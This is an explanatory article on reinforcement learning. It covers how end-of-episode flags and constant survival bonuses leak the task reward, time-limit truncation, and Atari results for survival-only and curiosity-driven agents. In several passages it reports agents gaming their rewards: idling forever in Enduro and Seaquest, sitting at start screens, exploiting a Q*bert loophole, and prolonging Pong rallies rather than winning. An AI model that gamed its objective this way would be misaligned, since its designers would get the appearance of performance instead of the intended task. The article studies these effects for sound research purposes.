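# End-of-episode signals and survival bonuses in reinforcement learning: how they reveal the task reward

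## Episodes, the done flag and the sign of the reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Everything the agent interacts with is called the environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot or a real one. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward. Designers therefore try to write a reward whose total is high when the agent does what they intended. In a game, this task reward is usually the score.

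Most tasks are divided into episodes. An episode is one run of the task, such as one game or one attempt at walking across a room. When an episode ends, the learning algorithm normally receives a one-bit signal called the done flag, and the environment resets to a starting state for the next run.

The environment's designer usually sets the done flag when the agent has failed or succeeded, so an agent that never sees the task reward can still learn something about it from the flag. In some games, it can learn enough to score well. One line of the learning rule makes this possible.

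### Where the flag acts

Rewards count for less the later they arrive. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the rate, and the discounted return from a given moment is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward that arrives 100 steps after the first is multiplied by about 0.37 in the return. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy.

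No one hands the agent its value function, so it has to estimate one. It could play each episode to the end and add up what it received. Many algorithms take a shortcut called bootstrapping: after a single step they estimate the return as the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the next state, s′. The estimate for the current state then moves towards this target:

target = r + γV(s′)

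At the end of an episode there is no next step to look forward to, and the second term drops out:

target = r

Programmers combine the two cases in one line using the flag d, which is 1 at the end of an episode and 0 otherwise: target = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′). Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for a popular software toolkit, gives the rule in this form. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same operation as setting the discount factor to 0 in a terminal state.

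When the done flag is set, the learner treats everything after that point as worth zero. This is equivalent to the agent entering an absorbing state, an imagined state that it never leaves and where it receives zero reward at every step. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to describe episodes that end and episodes that don't with a single formula. The zero is a convention, and it causes problems for some imitation learners, whose rewards are learned. Ending the episode is worse for the agent than continuing if continuing would have brought 50, and better if it would have brought −50.

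### A constant reward per step

The cleanest case is an agent that receives the same reward c at every step and nothing else. This reward contains no information about the task, since it is the same for every action in every state. An episode of T steps returns

G = c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c

Multiplying by γ and subtracting cancels all but two terms, which leaves G − γG = c − γ^T c, and so

G = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

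The only thing in this expression that the agent's behaviour can influence is T. At γ = 0.99 the numbers are as follows.

| Length of episode | Return with c = +1 | Return with c = −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 9.6 | −9.6 |
| 100 steps | 63.4 | −63.4 |
| 500 steps | 99.3 | −99.3 |
| without end | 100 | −100 |

A positive constant reward c favours the longest possible episode, and a negative one favours the shortest. If the constant is the only reward, only its sign affects the ranking of episodes, because doubling c doubles every return and leaves their order unchanged.

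Discounting starts from the present step, so an agent with c = +1 has as much reason to survive late in an episode as early on. In the table, steps after the first 500 add less than one point to the return, but those 500 steps are counted from the present, not from the start of the episode. At step 10 or step 10,000, an agent about to fail on the current step compares a return of 1 with a return of 63.4 for lasting 100 steps.

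The inverted pendulum task in Pardo and colleagues' experiments closely fits the formula above. The agent earns +1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright, up to a limit of 1,000 steps. The returns of their better agents approach 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 with no discounting. When the agent's input also included the time remaining, its estimated values fell as the limit approached, along an exponential curve with discounting and a straight line without it, as the formula implies.

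Adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of a T-step episode by c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), so a positive c increases the return of longer episodes by more, even if the original rewards favoured shorter ones. Under a fixed horizon, where every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change their ranking. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that when episode lengths vary, an arbitrary constant in a learned reward can determine whether ending the episode is desirable at all.

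Now suppose that the environment still resets but the learner never receives the flag. Researchers call this masking. The state that follows the last step of one episode is then simply the first state of the next, and the target is c + γV(s′) at every step without exception. The value that satisfies this everywhere is the solution of V = c + γV:

V = c/(1 − γ)

That is 100 for c = +1 and −100 for c = −1, in every state and under every policy. Failure costs nothing, success gains nothing, and the constant no longer favours any behaviour over any other. (A neural network's estimates will wobble around this value during training, but the wobble has no consistent direction.)

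The preference for long or short episodes therefore comes entirely from the done flag, which sets the value of the future to zero. Compensating for that zero while keeping the flag removes the preference. If the last step's reward is c/(1 − γ) instead of c, every episode has a return of c/(1 − γ), and the agent is again indifferent to episode length. With γ = 0.99 and c = +1, the final reward would be 100.

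Ordinary per-step bonuses lack that closing payment. Potential-based shaping is a family of extra rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ is some function of the state. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the intermediate terms cancel and the total depends only on where the episode began. The final payment of 100 is a special case of this shaping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions that language models write, contrasts this family with repeated per-step bonuses, which can favour longer runs or a delayed end.

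### Why the end of an episode gives the task away

In the textbook pole-balancing task, a cart moves along a track with a pole hinged to it, and the episode ends when the pole tips too far or the cart runs off the track. A reward of +1 per step makes the undiscounted return equal to the number of steps before failure. In a textbook maze task, the episode ends at the exit, and designers often give −1 per step so that the agent learns to reach it quickly. Both rewards are constant, so everything specific to the pole or the maze is in the rule for ending the episode.

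If the signs are swapped, the agents learn to drop the pole and to avoid the exit. So the designer needs to know whether an end means failure or success, as well as when episodes end, and has usually used that knowledge in picking the sign. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) makes the choice explicit. For a landing task, where the end of an episode generally means success, it restricts the learned rewards to negative values so that the agent has no incentive to prolong the episode. For two other tasks, whose episodes all have the same length, it defaults to positive rewards. Someone who gives an agent +1 per step in a game that ends on failure has likewise used knowledge of the game, even though the reward seems to contain no information about the task.

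*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) notes that the done flag can leak the true reward in this way. How much it leaks depends on how closely episode length tracks the task reward. They are identical in pole balancing but only correlated in most tasks, where an agent that pursues longer episodes will do well to the extent that the two are correlated.

Designers of simulated robots use early stopping as a training aid. Ending a run as soon as the robot leaves the useful range of states saves a lot of wasted simulation, but the sign of the reward can undermine this. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines early stops combined with purely negative rewards, in this case costs that a pendulum accumulates at each step. The combination creates a false optimum, where swinging out of bounds ends the episode and so stops the costs.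 The paper discusses two remedies, a penalty on the final step or a survival bonus, which is a constant positive reward for every step before the end. It argues that the earlier literature had not stressed the danger enough, although survival bonuses were already common in benchmark tasks.

The size of the bonus matters again once other rewards are present. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then scored the resulting policies without the bonus. The default value of 1 did clearly best. Without a bonus, the agent had too much difficulty discovering even a basic walking gait. With a bonus of 5, training maximized the bonus at the expense of the other reward terms. The experiment used one walker and one learning algorithm, so the particular values will not carry over to other robots. But the failure at 5 is what the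 formula predicts when the constant outweighs the other rewards.

### Flags, resets and time limits

The done flag and the reset usually occur together, but the reset changes the state of the environment and the flag changes the learning target. Masking removes only the flag, so the environment still resets.

The reverse also occurs, and the standard example is the deep Q-network, an influential Atari-playing system from 2015. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that in games with several lives, its designers could attach a terminal state to the loss of each life, so that the agent would learn to avoid losing one. The learner then treats future reward as zero after each lost life, although the game continues with the next life and resets only once. Depending on this choice, "episode" in a paper on Atari may mean a life or a whole game.

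Most training runs also have a time limit that ends each episode after some number of steps, partly to keep an agent from wandering in circles forever. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that this limit is not part of the task. A robot that is still upright at step 1,000 has not failed, and it would have received more reward if the simulation had continued. Ending an episode this way is called truncation. Termination is an end that belongs to the task, such as falling or reaching a goal, after which no more reward is possible.

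The correct target is r at termination and r + γV(s′) at truncation, where s′ is the last state the agent reached in that episode. The truncated target includes V(s′) because more reward could have followed. A learner that sets future value to zero in both cases gets conflicting targets for the same state, depending on whether the time limit ended the episode there, and learns an average of them.

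Pardo and colleagues compared two ways of handling a time limit on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents in episodes of at most 200 steps, then let them run for up to a million. Of the 40 agents that treated the time limit as a real end, the best lasted 7,238 steps. Of the 40 that bootstrapped through the limit, seven reached the full million steps, or more than two hours of hopping.

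For years the standard software made this mistake easy. OpenAI's Gym toolkit reported the end of an episode with a single done flag that covered both cases. Version 0.26 split the flag into "terminated" and "truncated", according to Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide*. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents Gym's maintained successor, which keeps the split. Each step now returns the observation, the reward, the two flags and a slot for extra information. Only "terminated" should remove future rewards from the learning target. However, if the time limit is part of the task, as in a match of fixed length, running out of time counts as termination, and the agent then needs to observe how much time remains.

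The termination flag reveals information about the goal because its timing depends on the agent's behaviour, whereas a cut-off that comes at step 1,000 regardless of what the agent does reveals none.

### The rules of Breakout

Much of the evidence on survival rewards comes from Atari games, and Breakout is the usual example. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) describes the version its agent played. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. The player scores only by destroying bricks, and the ball speeds up as fewer bricks remain. The player has five lives and loses one whenever the ball gets past the paddle.

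The agent has four actions: left, right, do nothing and fire. The fire button launches each ball. Until the agent presses it, no ball is in play, so the agent cannot score or lose a life.

A full wall is worth 432 points. A second wall appears once the first is cleared, but there is no third, so the score is capped at 864. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) noticed the cap when none of their episodes scored above it. They then patched the game so that the wall kept coming back. Average scores rose by less than 8%, so the cap had barely limited their agents, though it does compress the differences between strong ones. The cap doesn't limit survival time, because an agent that has scored 864 can keep returning the ball for as long as the simulation allows, even with nothing left to hit.

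Below the cap, too, a longer life can bring a lower score. Early in a game, survival and score rise together, because an agent must return the ball to break bricks. Sequeira and Gervasio studied an agent that they had deliberately left short of optimal play. Later in a game, it often had only a few bricks left and kept the ball bouncing through empty space in a continuous loop. They recorded each life separately and sorted the recordings into groups. In one group, a life lasted about 2,880 steps on average and scored 318 points. In another, the agent broke through the wall at both sides, let the ball bounce around above it, and scored 359 points in 740 steps. An undiscounted survival bonus of +1 per step would have been almost four times as large for the slower lives.

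## Rewarding only survival in Breakout and six other Atari games

Burda and colleagues write that in some Atari games, an artificial reward of +1 for every step the agent is alive and 0 when it dies is enough for a high score. Their example is Breakout, where the agent will try to lengthen the episode and will collect points as a result. They give this as a reason for withholding the end-of-episode signal, or done flag, from their own agents, but their paper reports no experiment with such a reward.

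Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) tested this in a side experiment in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, a paper on imitation learning, in which agents learn from recorded behaviour. They trained agents on seven Atari games with a reward of +1 at every step and nothing else. This reward and the earlier one differ by one point on the final step, which doesn't change how they rank episodes.

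### The experiment

The paper's main subject is D-REX, a method that learns a reward function from a mediocre player's games. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations by a partly trained agent. They trained a neural network to copy the demonstrator's actions, then ran the copy with increasing proportions of random actions, from 2% to 100%. They assumed that more random play is worse, so they trained a second network on pairs of clips to give a higher total reward to the less random one. They then trained a new agent on the learned reward and used the game score only to evaluate the agent.

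This last stage uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Before a learned reward reaches PPO, it passes through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so every step earns a positive reward whatever the network has learned. If the network had learned nothing and output 0 for every frame, the agent would receive 0.5 per step, which ranks episodes in the same order as +1 per step. Brown and colleagues ran the survival-only agents to test whether this built-in survival bonus could explain D-REX's results.

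Apart from the reward, the set-up was the same as for D-REX. The researchers used the PPO implementation in OpenAI's Baselines library with its default settings and trained for 50 million frames with nine parallel workers. For each game, they trained three agents from different random seeds and reported the best agent's average score over 20 plays.

| Game | Demonstrators' average | Best demonstration | Survival-only | D-REX |
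| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 5,583.5 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 68.85 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 17,073.75 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 624 | 1,122.5 |

The survival-only agents beat the demonstrators' average in four games, and in three of those (Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert) they also beat the best demonstration. D-REX outscored them in every game except Pong, and Brown and colleagues conclude that it had learned more than a bonus for staying alive. Enduro and Seaquest support that conclusion most clearly. In Beam Rider, Pong, Q*bert and Space Invaders, the gap between the two methods is smaller than one standard deviation of D-REX's scores. The table also shows only the best of three training runs, so other seeds might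 well have changed the order in some of these games.

### What the agent could see, and who launched the ball

Brown and colleagues blanked out the score, the number of lives and other indicators, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest, in the frames given to the reward network. A survival-only agent has no reward network, and the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers also edited the frames that PPO used to choose actions. This probably matters little here, because a visible score gives no direct information about a reward that ignores points, although a visible count of lives could help the agent judge how close the episode is to ending.

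The software around the game could matter more. Researchers usually run Atari games inside wrappers, small programs that change how the agent interacts with the game. One common wrapper presses the fire button after every reset, so the agent doesn't have to start the game. Another reports a lost life as the end of an episode. Either would make Breakout easier for a survival-only agent, but the paper doesn't name the wrappers it used.

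With an automatic launch, the agent can't survive by leaving the ball out of play. Ending the episode at each lost life makes a missed ball reduce the agent's return much more. Suppose that each of the five lives lasts 100 steps and that the agent is about to miss its first ball. If the miss ends the episode, the agent's return at γ = 0.99 is 1, compared with 63.4 for lasting another 100 steps. If the episode continues until the last life is gone, a miss still leaves 400 steps to come. The return is then 98.2 with the miss and 99.3 without it, so the agent has little incentive to hit the first ball.

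Brown and colleagues found that in Breakout, copies of the demonstrator that played without any randomness could get stuck after missing a ball because they never pressed fire. So no wrapper was launching the ball after every lost life when the researchers generated these games, but they may have used different wrappers when they trained agents with PPO.

### Games in which the agent has to play to survive

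In Breakout, each successful return keeps the agent alive and sends the ball back towards the bricks, so an agent rewarded only for survival still learns the basic skill of the game. However, it has no reason to aim, because it gets the same reward whether the ball breaks a valuable brick or passes through empty space.

D-REX's learned reward distinguishes to some extent between an intact wall and one with bricks missing. Brown and colleagues searched a set of Breakout games for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted reward, and found many bricks missing in the highest and an intact wall in the lowest. The network's output depended mostly on the remaining bricks. This gives the agent a reason to clear the wall, which a constant reward does not, and may explain why D-REX scored 94.7 to the constant reward's 68.85.

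In Beam Rider, the player steers a ship and shoots at enemy ships, some of which fire back. Destroying an attacker removes a threat and earns points. The survival-only agent scored 5,583.5, about two and a half times the best demonstration's score, although it received no reward for hitting anything.

The survival-only agent scored only 624 points in Space Invaders, less than the best demonstration, although the game looks similar. A likely reason is that the player can also avoid enemy fire by dodging or sheltering behind a barrier, neither of which earns points.

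The survival-only agent scored 17,073.75 points in Q*bert, 22 times the demonstrators' average, but this result is harder to interpret. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies, including a snake called Coily, give chase. Brown and colleagues note that their D-REX agent used a known loophole in the game that allows nearly unlimited points. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced D-REX's predecessor, T-REX, describes a related trick in which the agent learned to score repeatedly by luring Coily into jumping off the edge of the pyramid. This also gets rid of a pursuer, so an agent trained only to survive could plausibly have learned it too. The D-REX paper doesn't describe how the survival-only agent played, so its score may reflect a quirk of Q*bert more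 than a general connection between survival and score.

In Pong, a survival reward encourages a weak player to draw level with its opponent, but not to win. A game ends when either side reaches 21 points, and the final score is the difference between the two sides. An agent that loses 21–20 has played 41 points, compared with 21 for one that loses 21–0, so it survives longer if the rallies are of similar length. Winning ends the episode just as losing does, so an agent rewarded only for survival would do best to keep a rally going forever.

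In Pong, the survival-only agent lost by 5.3 points on average, whereas the demonstrators won by 3.7. Pong was the only game in which it beat D-REX, but neither agent played well. T-REX learned its Pong reward from games ranked by score, but Brown and colleagues report in the T-REX paper that this reward favoured longer games without a clear win or loss. The agent trained on it also lost on average, by 2.0 points.

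### Surviving by doing nothing

Brown and colleagues attribute the scores of 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest to the fact that an agent can prolong an episode of either game indefinitely by doing nothing. Enduro is a car race in which the player scores by overtaking, so a car that never sets off scores nothing. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, shoots at enemies and rescues divers. The score of 1 is an average over 20 games, or 20 points in total.

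An agent that idles through an endless episode earns the maximum return, so idling isn't a failure to learn. Even a perfect player that never lost a life could do no better, and any agent that risks being shot does worse than one that stays where it is.

Too little training can't fully explain the survival-only agent's zero in Enduro, because D-REX reached 247.9 with the same amount of training. Slow learning may still have contributed. When the T-REX researchers trained PPO on the true score, which rewards overtaking, it earned nothing in Enduro for more than 3,000 updates, or about 3 million steps at the update size given in the D-REX paper.

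Breakout contains the same trap, since an agent that never presses fire collects the maximum return with a score of zero. The survival-only agent scored 68.85, so it evidently didn't do this. One possible reason is that a wrapper launched the ball. Another is that the agent never discovered that it could wait. Early in training, an agent chooses its actions almost at random, and fire is one of four, so the chance that it presses fire within ten steps is about 94%. Once the ball is in play, learning to return it is the most direct way to raise the reward.

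If no wrapper launches the ball, a later agent rewarded only for survival could learn to survive longer by not launching it. It could even play four lives normally and then not launch the fifth ball. Longer survival also stops raising the score at the maximum of 864 points, but the agent in this experiment scored only 68.85.

Brown and colleagues encountered idling in D-REX itself. The learned reward often included a small positive amount for staying alive, and the trained agent sometimes sat at the start screen, collecting these rewards almost endlessly. To fix this, they added four 500-step recordings for each game in which the player takes no action. They ranked these below all the other demonstrations, so the reward network learned to give idle frames a lower reward.

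After the sigmoid, idling still earns something, and whether play is worth more depends on how long the agent can keep it up. Suppose that play earns p per step and lasts T steps, while idling earns q per step forever. Play has a return of p(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) and idling has q/(1 − γ), so play is better when

p(1 − γ^T) > q

With the survival-only reward, p and q are both 1 and the inequality never holds. As an invented example, if play earns p = 0.6 and idling earns q = 0.1, then at γ = 0.99 play is better if it lasts at least 19 steps. If idling earns 0.5 instead, play has to last at least 179 steps. An agent that still loses quickly could then do better by not playing, even though the reward network assigns a higher reward to active play. The no-action recordings therefore have to push the reward for idle frames well below the reward for play.

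The remedy relies on knowledge about the task, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that doing nothing is often worse than trying, but accept that it may be best in extremely risky settings, and leave such cases to future work. The no-action recordings also complicate the comparison with survival-only agents, which had no equivalent, because some of D-REX's advantage in Enduro and Seaquest may come from the added information that idling is bad.

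T-REX's results suggest that other evidence can serve the same purpose. It learned from 12 games per task, ranked by their true scores, and reached 586.8 in Enduro and 747.3 in Seaquest. Its reward network apparently learned to reward progress from these correctly ranked examples. D-REX uses a cruder ranking, based only on how much noise the researchers added.

### How high the scores are

Beating the demonstrators is a weak test, because Brown and colleagues deliberately chose demonstrators that played far worse than PPO can. Their tables don't include an agent trained on the true score, so scores for such an agent have to come from other papers.

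In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a PPO agent on the true Breakout score for 10 million time steps, and it scored 360.3 points. The survival-only agent scored 68.85, which is 19% of that. When they removed the score display from the screen, their agent scored 258.5, and the survival-only agent's score is 27% of that.

Nikulin and colleagues provide a comparison for five of the seven games. Like Brown and colleagues, they used PPO from the Baselines library with default settings. They trained five agents per game for 50 million steps and tested each on 8,192 games. The figures after ± in the table are standard deviations.

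| Game | Survival-only | PPO trained on the true score | Survival-only as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 5,583.5 | 6,949 ± 2,569 | 80% |
| Breakout | 68.85 | 618 ± 209 | 11% |
| Enduro | 0 | 3,808 ± 1,670 | 0% |
| Seaquest | 1 | 1,920 ± 37 | 0.05% |
| Space Invaders | 624 | 3,867 ± 3,627 | 16% |

These comparisons are rough, partly because it's unclear how long Brown and colleagues trained their agents. Their D-REX paper gives a figure of 50 million frames but doesn't make clear whether that includes skipped frames. OpenAI's instructions for Baselines do include them, counting 40 million Atari frames as 10 million time steps because the agent normally acts once every four frames. On that count, Brown and colleagues trained for 12.5 million steps, a little longer than Michaud and colleagues and a quarter as long as Nikulin and colleagues. If the 50 million frames don't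 include skipped ones, they trained for as long as Nikulin and colleagues.

Published PPO results also vary considerably between software libraries, according to a post on the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Libraries that matched the details of one particular Baselines version gave fairly similar scores. Nikulin and colleagues' results are therefore the better comparison for software, and Michaud and colleagues' are probably better for training length.

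The papers' reporting methods favour the survival-only agents, because Brown and colleagues report the best of three seeds, while Nikulin and colleagues report the average of five. Even so, the agents trained on the true score did four to nine times as well in Breakout. Differences in protocol seem unlikely to explain a gap that large, although only a direct comparison in one set-up could rule this out.

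Breakout, the example Burda and colleagues chose, is weak support for their claim. An agent rewarded only for survival scored 68.85 points, twice the demonstrators' level but only about a sixth of the points available in the first wall. Beam Rider is a better example. The survival-only score there is within one standard deviation of the average for agents trained on the true score, so in at least one game a constant reward and a done flag worked nearly as well as the true score.

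The experiment doesn't isolate the done flag's contribution, since Brown and colleagues report no survival-only run without it. In theory, an agent trained that way would have no reason to return the ball in Breakout. Such a run would show how much of the 5,583.5 points in Beam Rider, or the 68.85 in Breakout, came from the flag.

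## Curious agents that are never told an episode has ended

Without the done flag, a survival-only agent would have nothing to learn, because every state would have the same value. The agents in Burda and colleagues' curiosity study trained without the flag or the score, but their reward varied from state to state. It was an intrinsic reward, meaning that each agent computed it for itself, and it was based on the agent's own prediction errors.

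### Prediction error as a reward

The agent computes its reward in four steps:

1. A neural network φ, the embedding, converts the current observation x (the last four frames of the game, in greyscale) into 512 numbers called features.
2. A second network f, the forward model, predicts the features of the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action a.
3. The game moves on, and φ converts the new observation x′ into its actual features.
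4. The agent receives the squared distance between the predicted and actual features as its reward:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The forward model trains on the agent's experience, so its errors shrink in situations the agent encounters often. PPO, the same learning algorithm as in the survival-only experiment, then shifts the policy towards situations the model still predicts badly.

Burda and colleagues compared several embeddings. Predicting raw pixels worked badly in every environment, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the error. Random features and inverse-dynamics features did well enough for the full set of Atari games. Random features come from a network whose random initial weights are never updated. For inverse-dynamics features, the network is trained to infer which action led from one observation to the next, so the features should mainly capture things the agent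 can control.

A curious agent's reward is a squared prediction error, so it is never negative. If a done flag sets the value of everything after death to zero, dying can never be better than continuing, because living another step can't reduce the agent's return. The flag therefore gives the agent an implicit survival bonus. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a theoretical paper, treats death as an absorbing state and points out that the reward in that state determines how the agent values dying. The done flag makes this reward zero, the lowest a curious agent can receive.

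Burda and colleagues normalize the rewards by dividing them by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the discounted returns. This doesn't remove the bonus, because it changes the size of the rewards but not their sign.

In its general form, the curiosity reward is the surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability density that the model assigned to what happened. For a normal distribution with fixed variance σ², this equals the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant that can be positive or negative. Burda and colleagues drop the constant and use only the squared error. Like any constant reward, it would affect the agent's behaviour only if the agent received the end-of-episode flag.

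The hidden bonus shrinks as the forward model improves, but it needn't vanish. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses an agent that can keep a random display switched on. Rewards based on prediction still favour the display when the agent knows the odds and has nothing left to learn. An agent with such a source of randomness would have a permanent reason to stay alive if it also received the end-of-episode flag.

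### What dying is worth

Burda and colleagues solve this by masking the end-of-episode flag, so that at game over the agent bootstraps from the opening screen of the next game. The agent then treats death as an ordinary transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

An invented example shows how this changes the agent's choice. Suppose that a half-broken wall in Breakout pays 0.5 per step in prediction error, and that the agent can keep earning this forever by returning the ball. At γ = 0.99, this is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. The start of a game is familiar and pays only 0.1 per step, but after 200 steps the wall is half-broken again. The opening screen is then worth

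V(opening) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99²⁰⁰ × 50 ≈ 15.4

Suppose also that the ball sometimes settles into a loop through empty space, which gives a reward of 0.05 per step and has a value of 5 if it goes on forever. The table leaves out the current step's reward and multiplies the next state's value by γ.

| Situation | Playing on | Dying, with the flag | Dying, without the flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
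| Half-broken wall | 49.5 | 0 | 15.2 |
| Repetitive loop | 5.0 | 0 | 15.2 |

With the end-of-episode flag, the agent should stay alive in both situations, however dull the loop is. Without the flag, dying at the half-broken wall still leaves the agent 34.3 worse off, but an agent in the loop does better to lose the ball and start again.

Burda and colleagues explain the Breakout agent's behaviour in much the same way. Each brick removed makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so the agent scores points as a by-product. When it runs out of lives, the wall returns to a uniform state that the agent has seen many times, so the agent tries to stay alive even though it never receives an end-of-episode signal.

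This incentive is weaker early in a game because the wall resets only after the fifth life is lost, so the first four missed balls merely interrupt play. Clearing the wall also brings up a new one. OpenAI's blog post *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports a spike in intrinsic reward when the agent first cleared the level, after several hours of training. Once that event becomes familiar, the agent may have less reason to finish a wall than to keep an unusual pattern of bricks in play.

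### Results with no score and no flag

The study covers 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated-robot tasks and two 3D mazes. Burda and colleagues generally trained three agents per setting, from different random seeds. In the Atari experiments on pure curiosity, they used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored more than a random player in 75% of the 48 Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. The caption to the full set of learning curves gives 71% and 67% for most of training. Beating random play is a low bar, but Burda and colleagues also report that some scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game's own reward.

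Burda and colleagues found that curious agents scored worse than random agents in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey. They say such failures may occur because the score has little to do with what the agent explores, or because the agent explores inefficiently.

In Pong, the average episode grew longer while the score levelled off, and Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent was maximizing the number of times the ball bounced. OpenAI reports that the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win, even against the game's built-in opponent. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually became so long that the Atari emulator malfunctioned. A survival bonus would also favour endless rallies, but these agents received no end-of-episode signal and so had no such bonus, which means that long episodes alone are poor evidence of a survival bonus.

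None of the study's runs compares an agent that receives the flag with an otherwise identical agent that doesn't. The results show that a curious agent can learn to score in many games without the flag, but not how much the flag would have raised or lowered the scores, or how many games it would have made "too simple", as Burda and colleagues argue. In a few sparse-reward games, they used the flag and also added the score to the reward, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

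### Separate endings for curiosity and score

The missing comparison is available for a different curiosity reward, in one game. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced this reward, which depends only on how unfamiliar an observation is. A target network with fixed random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers for observations the agent has encountered, and its squared error is the bonus. Random network distillation (RND) has no random outcome to predict, because the target network always gives the same output for the same observation. Its bonus is still never negative, so the done flag would again turn it into a survival bonus.

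The researchers tested RND most thoroughly on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rooms full of deadly obstacles and few chances to score points. The first level has 24 rooms. Losing a life didn't end an episode in these experiments, so the comparison concerns only what happens at game over.

Agents trained without the game score in their reward found more rooms and scored more points when their intrinsic returns continued past game over than when those returns ended there. In the non-episodic setting with a discount factor of 0.999, one run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700.

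So the flag hindered the agent in Montezuma's Revenge, whereas Burda and colleagues expected it to make Breakout too easy. The same survival bonus explains both effects, because it encourages returning the ball in Breakout but discourages the dangerous jumps that lead to new rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues give the example of Alice, a player who must pull off a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. If she treats game over as the end of all future reward, she may be too cautious to try, even though failing would only mean replaying the part of the game she already knows.

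Unlike curiosity returns, score returns should stop at game over. If they continued, an agent could gain by repeatedly collecting an easy reward near the start and dying deliberately. At γ = 0.99, a point that the agent collects immediately and then every 20 steps is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²⁰), or about 5.5, compared with 1 if the return ends at game over.

The team therefore trained two value estimates, one for each reward. The score's estimate stops at game over and the intrinsic one bootstraps through it. Returns are sums of rewards, so the two estimates can simply be added:

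V = V_score + V_intrinsic

When the reward included the score, agents with non-episodic intrinsic returns still reached more rooms than those with episodic ones, but the difference was smaller and the average scores were similar. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score helped preserve useful behaviour in both groups. They also expected two value estimates to help even when both rewards stopped at game over, but found no benefit over a single estimate.

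OpenAI's blog post describes a bug that accidentally created the opposite arrangement. It set an array to zero, which made the score returns continue across episodes. The team noticed only because the score's value estimate looked "suspiciously periodic", presumably because it rose and fell with each restart. RND's performance improved significantly each time the team fixed a bug, but the post gives no separate figure for this fix.

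Once a trained agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with hazards, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations are hard to reach, so they remain rare in the agent's experience and continue to produce a bonus. The separate treatment of the two returns probably contributes, since only the score's return ends with each game. An agent that expects no more points loses almost no estimated future score by dying, and its intrinsic returns continue into the next game.

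The ablation covers only Montezuma's Revenge, which is an unusual game. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compares several exploration bonuses, including RND, on 60 Atari games, using the same learning algorithm for each. The bonuses helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but brought no meaningful overall gain over occasional random actions. The comparison didn't test the treatment of episode ends, but its results are a reason not to assume that a benefit found in Montezuma's Revenge would appear in other games.

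### Deaths that remain visible

The agent can still observe death when the end-of-episode flag is masked. In Breakout, it sees the last ball disappear and then an intact wall, and its value network can learn that this sequence leads to a less interesting part of the game. In RND's plot of the bonus over one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, several spikes coincide with the loss of a life, so losing a life also affects the intrinsic reward directly.

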